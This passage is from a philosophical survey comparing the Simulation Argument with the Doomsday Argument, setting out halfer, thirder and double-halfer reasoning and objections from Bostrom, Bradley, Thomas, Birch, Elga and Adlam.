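A few people have argued that the two arguments contain the same mistake. One is the correspondent Bostrom was answering in the email exchange, who imagined someone almost certain that we aren't simulated and that a posthuman civilisation would run many simulations. By Bostrom's reasoning, this person should conclude that humanity will die out before becoming posthuman. The correspondent said this was precisely the Doomsday Argument, and bad Bayesian reasoning. A forum post, *Perspective Reasoning’s Counter to The Doomsday Argument*, attributes the controversies over both arguments and over Sleeping Beauty to a single error, "perspective inconsistency".

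There is some reason to treat the two arguments together. Bostrom says that his bland principle is a trivial special case of a much stronger principle, which he defends in his book. So if you accept the Doomsday Argument because you accept random sampling in general, it's hard to see how you could refuse to apply it to simulations. But you can reject the general principle and still accept the bland one, because a special case can be true when the general principle is false. You would then lose one reason for believing the bland principle, leaving only the DNA and betting arguments to support it.

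The correspondent is also right that anyone who has proof that they are unsimulated, and infers from it that few simulations exist, is using doomsday reasoning. But people who doubt that they are simulated usually have no proof and just find the idea incredible. If they also expect simulated people to vastly outnumber everyone else, their credences are inconsistent, and you can show this without the Doomsday Argument.

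Lewis's disanalogies mainly undermine the idea that two arguments using the same rule must be accepted or rejected together, since a thirder can apply one rule to both arguments and still accept only one of them. That idea is closer to the truth for halfers who use the wide reference class and aren't persuaded by Lewis's distinction between a small total and a short future. They have to take both arguments seriously, but they can't be nearly certain of both conclusions. In the example with three futures, their credence is about one half that humanity ends early and about one half that they are simulated.

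## Where the views part: counting observers and trusting our evidence

Halfers and thirders can both take the Simulation Argument seriously, but they reach very different credences in being simulated. Lewis returned to this difference in a 2023 article with Don Fallis. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers think it moderately likely that we are simulated, but Lewis and Fallis argue that the same premises, combined with orthodox reasoning about self-location, make it almost certain.

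### From moderately likely to almost certain

Lewis and Fallis use "orthodox reasoning" to mean the thirder's reasoning. Suppose you follow Bostrom's suggestion and give a credence of 1/3 to there being many simulations, with 999 simulated people for every unsimulated one. A halfer's credence in being simulated is then about 1/3. A thirder multiplies the weight of the many-simulations hypothesis by 1,000, so their credence in being simulated is 0.997.

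Starting from a much lower credence may not help. If you assign a one-in-a-million chance to there being a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, thirder reasoning still raises your credence to 0.999.

Several independent arguments support the thirder answer, including Elga's, arguments from betting, and arguments from scoring rules, which measure how accurate a credence is. Ackermans (2024) adds another in *Sleeping Beauty*, imagining that Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. Presumably, the dreaming Beauty gives 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. When she finds herself awake, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves three equally likely possibilities.

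Beauty is one person who wakes up at different times, whereas simulated people are different people. Lewis and Fallis cite a 2004 paper in which Elga treats uncertainty about who you are like uncertainty about what time it is. They also think the scoring arguments carry over, with the expected score calculated for someone who doesn't know which person she is.

Thirder arguments that rely on Beauty ruling something out are harder to apply to simulations. If the coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday, so when she wakes she can rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. If nobody runs simulations, there is no sleeping simulated person whose place you might have occupied, so you have nothing to rule out. Lewis and Fallis see this as a limitation of these arguments, since the thirder conclusion follows in many cases without them. A critic could reply that the thirder answer holds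 only where there is something to rule out, but would then have to explain away the betting and scoring arguments.

The most direct way to resist the conclusion is to reject thirder reasoning, as Bostrom does. One of his objections uses an extreme version of Sleeping Beauty in which she wakes a million times if the coin lands tails. On waking, a thirder Beauty is almost certain that a fair coin landed tails. Lewis and Fallis use the same arithmetic, with simulated people in place of wakings.

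### The double-halfer's answer

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, proposes a "hybrid" model of his own, which Lewis and Fallis classify as double-halfing. Applied to the earlier examples, with two equally likely totals for humanity and even odds on there being many simulations, double-halfing gives an interesting combination:

| | Credence in the small total, knowing your birth rank | Credence in being simulated |
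|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 0.999 | 0.4995 |
| Double-halfer | 0.5 | 0.4995 |
| Thirder | 0.5 | 0.998 |

So you don't have to be a thirder to reach Lewis's pair of verdicts. A double-halfer also ignores the Doomsday Argument and finds being simulated much more likely than someone who had never considered it would. But they don't reach the near-certainty of Lewis and Fallis.

This position requires an unusual rule for updating, though Bostrom says that his model only appears to violate conditionalisation. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum pointed out another awkward result. Suppose the researchers toss the coin that matters on Monday night and toss a second coin, which affects nothing, on Tuesday night. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that today's coin will land heads?

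- "Heads and Monday" has a credence of 1/2, and today's coin lands heads.
- "Tails and Monday" has 1/4, and today's coin lands tails.
- "Tails and Tuesday" has 1/4, and today's coin is equally likely to land either way.

That adds up to 5/8 for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. The ordinary halfer also gets 5/8, but double-halfers were trying to avoid this sort of result. A thirder gets 1/2.

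### Bradley's defence of the Doomsday Argument

Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, defends both the halfer answer to Sleeping Beauty and the Doomsday Argument. He thinks the effect evidence should have on your beliefs depends on how you got it. Suppose an urn contains one small ball if a coin lands heads, and a small ball and a large ball if it lands tails. You shake the urn until a ball falls out of a large hole, and the ball is small. Heads is now twice as likely as tails. But if the hole is too narrow for the large ball, you were certain to get a small one, so you have learned nothing about the coin.

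Bradley compares learning your birth rank to using the large hole. Somebody was going to be first however many people there were, but you might have been second. He doesn't need the two to be equally likely, because any chance that you were the second person is enough to favour the smaller population. He compares waking up to using the narrow hole. Beauty was bound to be awake on some day, and she can't observe a day that she sleeps through, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin.

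Thirders can accept what Bradley says about birth rank. Learning it shifts their odds towards the small total too, but from a different starting point. They disagree with him about whether waking up, or existing, had already favoured the larger number. On that question, Bradley answers thirders who say that Beauty gains new evidence when she wakes, but he sets aside Elga's argument and several others.

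Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a thirder argument that doesn't rely on new evidence. He holds that a known chance should fix your credence when your evidence leaves exactly one place you could be in each possible world. Beauty is in that situation after she hears "It's Monday", so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. She would also be in it if the researchers told her "Either the coin landed heads and it's Monday, or it landed tails and it's Tuesday", and her credence should again be 1/2. So "heads and Monday" must be as likely as each of the tails possibilities, and all three get 1/3. Thomas doesn't need the indifference principle that Elga used to compare the two tails possibilities.

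Thomas applies the same principle to doomsday. In his example, humanity has an equal chance of ending after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Now that you know where you are, your credence in the early end should be 1/2, so before you learned your rank, you should have favoured the long future by a million to one. Thomas admits that this is "ridiculously" confident. But he points out that someone with no idea who or when they are is already in a ridiculous position, and we shouldn't expect to have good intuitions about it.

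### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to favouring populous hypotheses comes from another of Bostrom's stories. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between the two theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the populous theory is already a trillion times as likely. Even if the experiment gave a result a thousand times as likely on the other theory, the philosopher would still favour the populous one by a billion to one.

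The thirder's treatment of doomsday uses the same rule, but there knowing your birth rank cancels its effect. Thomas describes a case where it wouldn't, in which the 100 quadrillion people in the long future are a million widely separated copies of the same 100 billion people. Knowing that you are the 70 billionth person in your group then leaves a million people you could be in that future, so by Thomas's reasoning you should favour it by a million to one. He accepts this, but points out that the probability of heads in an ordinary coin toss is still 1/2, as long as the expected number of your duplicates doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

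In *Immortal Beauty*, Jäger (2021) presents a similar problem. He argues that thirder reasoning would make a suitably placed Beauty confident that she will be reincarnated.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that self-indication is still better than self-sampling, and calls the presumptuous philosopher "a bullet that we should consider biting". In the simulation case nothing cancels the extra weight, so the near-certainty that Lewis and Fallis derive is the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion with computers in place of a large cosmos. Anyone who finds the philosopher's conclusion absurd should distrust Lewis and Fallis's result too. They would also lose the thirder's reason for rejecting the Doomsday Argument, and would need another, such as the double-halfer's.

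### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

All these calculations rely on Bostrom's estimates of computing power, which come from simulated physics if we are simulated. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom can't have it both ways. He identifies three claims that can't all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
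- We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated. Even the sight of your own hands doesn't count as evidence that you have physical ones.
- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first claim to estimate how many simulations there could be, and the second to apply his indifference principle. To hold both, he must reject the third, and Birch can't find a good reason to do so. One might object that even a simulated person can put a lower limit on real computing power, since a simulated computer can't be more powerful than the one it runs on. Birch replies that the simulators need only give somebody the impression that powerful computers are possible, which takes much less computing power than simulating one.

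Another defence relies on exact duplicates. If an unsimulated person and a simulated person have exactly the same experiences, and the unsimulated person has learned the true physics, then the simulated person has true beliefs about physics too. You could then be unsure which of them you are and still trust your beliefs about physics. But Birch thinks anyone is very unlikely to simulate an exact duplicate of a particular person. Without exact duplicates, you would need some reason to think that simulators are honest about physics, and he sees none.

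Bostrom could retreat to the weaker claim that either we are already simulated, or our physics is right and one of his three propositions is true. Birch accepts that this might be defensible but denies that it settles how confident you should be that you are simulated. In his altered version of Bostrom's DNA example, you hear that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of junk DNA, but only non-carriers can rely on hearing the true figure. Birch sees no reason why your credence in being a carrier should then be at least 60%.

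### Thomas's expected ratio

In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas offers an argument for being simulated that is meant to avoid Birch's objection. He asks how many simulated people you should expect for each unsimulated person if you assume you are unsimulated, rather than how many simulated people there actually are. On that assumption, the physics you observe is real, so you can use it. The ratio needs to be high only on average, even if it isn't high in the most likely case.

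In his example, you think that if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. To get from there to a credence, compare three possibilities:

| | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| No simulations, and you are unsimulated | 9 |
| Many simulations, and you are unsimulated | 1 |
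| Many simulations, and you are simulated | 100 |

The first two weights come from the 90% and the 10%. The third is 100 times the second because, if there are many simulations, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, the same as the expected ratio. Thomas proves that in general the odds are at least as high as the expected ratio.

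In Birch's altered DNA example, suppose that 60 of 100 people are carriers and that all 40 non-carriers hear the true figure. If the carriers also hear "60%", then 60 of the 100 people who hear it are carriers. If each carrier instead hears a random number from 1 to 100, then on average fewer than one carrier hears "60%", and nearly everyone who hears it is a non-carrier. So Thomas needs simulated people whose evidence looks like ours, which is why he counts only people on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. If we are unsimulated and our descendants simulate their ancestors, the simulated people should see roughly the same physics as we do.

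A halfer could accept Thomas's proof and still avoid his conclusion. Suppose the halfer's 10% credence in many simulations is the one they hold before assuming anything about whether they are simulated. Assuming that they are unsimulated is then strong evidence against many simulations, and lowers that credence to about 0.1%. The expected ratio is only about 0.11, and their credence in being simulated is about 10%. Thomas thinks we make the forecast as unsimulated people, much as Dieks thinks we forecast asteroid impacts already knowing the date. Both arguments therefore depend on what we already take for granted about where we are when we make ordinary forecasts. Thomas's answer leads him to the same pair of verdicts as Lewis, but by a different argument.

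Birch's second claim is also a problem for Thomas. Suppose we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. A simulator would probably save effort by simulating only the inhabited part and faking the rest, so knowing this would be evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas could count only people in vast, mostly lifeless universes, but then the expected ratio would fall. He tentatively replies that we may know only that the universe looks this way, as it would to simulated people too.

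Beliefs about hands may be less of a problem than beliefs about outer space. Thomas cites Chalmers's view that in a detailed enough simulation, the word "eyeballs" refers to whatever people there see with, so a simulated person who believes they have eyeballs is right.

Carlsmith prefers simulation arguments that make no empirical assumptions about computing power. That removes Birch's first claim, but it also gives up what was new about Bostrom's argument, that it drew a sceptical-sounding conclusion from ordinary science.

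### A secret laboratory

Lewis's 2013 paper has had little discussion, and some later writers on simulation cite it only in passing. Thomas uses it for a narrower point than its comparison with the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom has said that discovering a secret laboratory running huge numbers of simulated worlds should make you confident that you are simulated. Thomas credits Lewis with explaining why the discovery could do the reverse.

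Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. There are then 10,101 worlds, of which 101 run simulations. If you know all this, and every world has the same population, your credence in being unsimulated starts at 1 in 10,101. When you find the laboratory, you learn that you are in one of the 101, and your credence rises to 1 in 101. You are still probably simulated, but about 100 times as likely to be unsimulated as you were before.

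Thomas finds it curious that Lewis seems to treat the Simulation Argument as an inference from "there are no simulations in my world" to "I'm in a simulation". Bostrom's argument doesn't need that evidence. But this reading would help explain why Lewis found the Doomsday and Simulation Arguments so similar, since both would then start from a fact about your own situation.

### Boltzmann brains and self-undermining beliefs

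Birch's objection has a parallel in cosmology. On some theories, the universe is so large that random fluctuations produce countless conscious brains, known as Boltzmann brains, many of them with experiences just like yours. If you conclude that you are probably one of them, then your memories of learning cosmology are probably random noise, and you seem to have lost your reason for the conclusion. If you instead conclude that you are an ordinary human, the cosmology looks trustworthy again, and it again implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain.

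Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that this instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow a pill from what you think is an aspirin bottle. You then read the label, which says that the pill is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you had already ruled out every other way of seeing such a label, you should believe that you took Labelscramble, because you were much more likely to see those words if you had taken it. This reasoning doesn't require you to assume that you read the label correctly.

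The details can change the answer. If 50 strange explanations fit what you saw equally well, and you found them equally likely beforehand, each gets a probability of about 2%. If the drug usually produces gibberish, a readable label is strong evidence that you haven't taken it. Elga thinks something similar may be true of Boltzmann brains. They could have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, so a coherent human experience may be strong evidence that you live in a small universe without Boltzmann brains.

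That way out looks weaker for simulations, because someone who simulates their ancestors would want the simulated experiences to be coherent. Elga's analysis still helps Bostrom by suggesting that a belief in being simulated needn't undermine itself. But you would still need to know how likely simulated people are to see physics that allows enormous computers. Elga's analysis doesn't provide that probability, and Birch objects that we have no idea what it is.

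### Adlam's case against self-locating credences

Thirders, halfers and double-halfers all assume that there is a right way to divide your credence among the people you might be. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies this for pure self-locating uncertainty, where the candidates all exist in the same world and have identical experiences. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines seven duplicates of you who wake up with their hair dyed in the seven colours of the rainbow. You are one of them and haven't looked in a mirror. Most people would say that your credence in having green hair should be 1/7. Adlam replies that no physical process placed you in one of the seven bodies, so the 1/7 doesn't measure anything.

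The seven duplicates maximise their total winnings if they all bet as though each colour had a probability of 1/7. But that only matters if you care about all of them equally, and Adlam says that rationality doesn't require you to. For example, most Boltzmann brains vanish before they can spend any winnings, so you could sensibly bet that you aren't one. On her view, "You are probably simulated" should be replaced with "If you care equally about all your exact copies, act as if you are probably simulated".

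One objection is that if none of the people you could be are simulated, you can be certain that you aren't either, so if only one in 1,000 of them is simulated, you should be almost certain that you aren't. Adlam answers that the certainty in the first case comes from knowing that experiences like yours are incompatible with being simulated. A single simulated duplicate shows that they are compatible, so the second case isn't a slightly weaker version of the first.

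Adlam's argument applies most clearly to exact duplicates, and ancestor-simulations needn't contain any. But Birch thought exact duplicates were the only case in which you could doubt whether you are simulated and still trust your physics. Bostrom's indifference principle therefore faces an objection either way. If the simulated people are exactly like you, Adlam says you may divide your credence however you please. If they aren't, Birch asks why you should believe there are so many of them.

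Adlam's view is less disruptive for the Doomsday Argument. She thinks it favours the double-halfer's answer to Sleeping Beauty, and a double-halfer doesn't change their forecast for humanity when they learn their birth rank.
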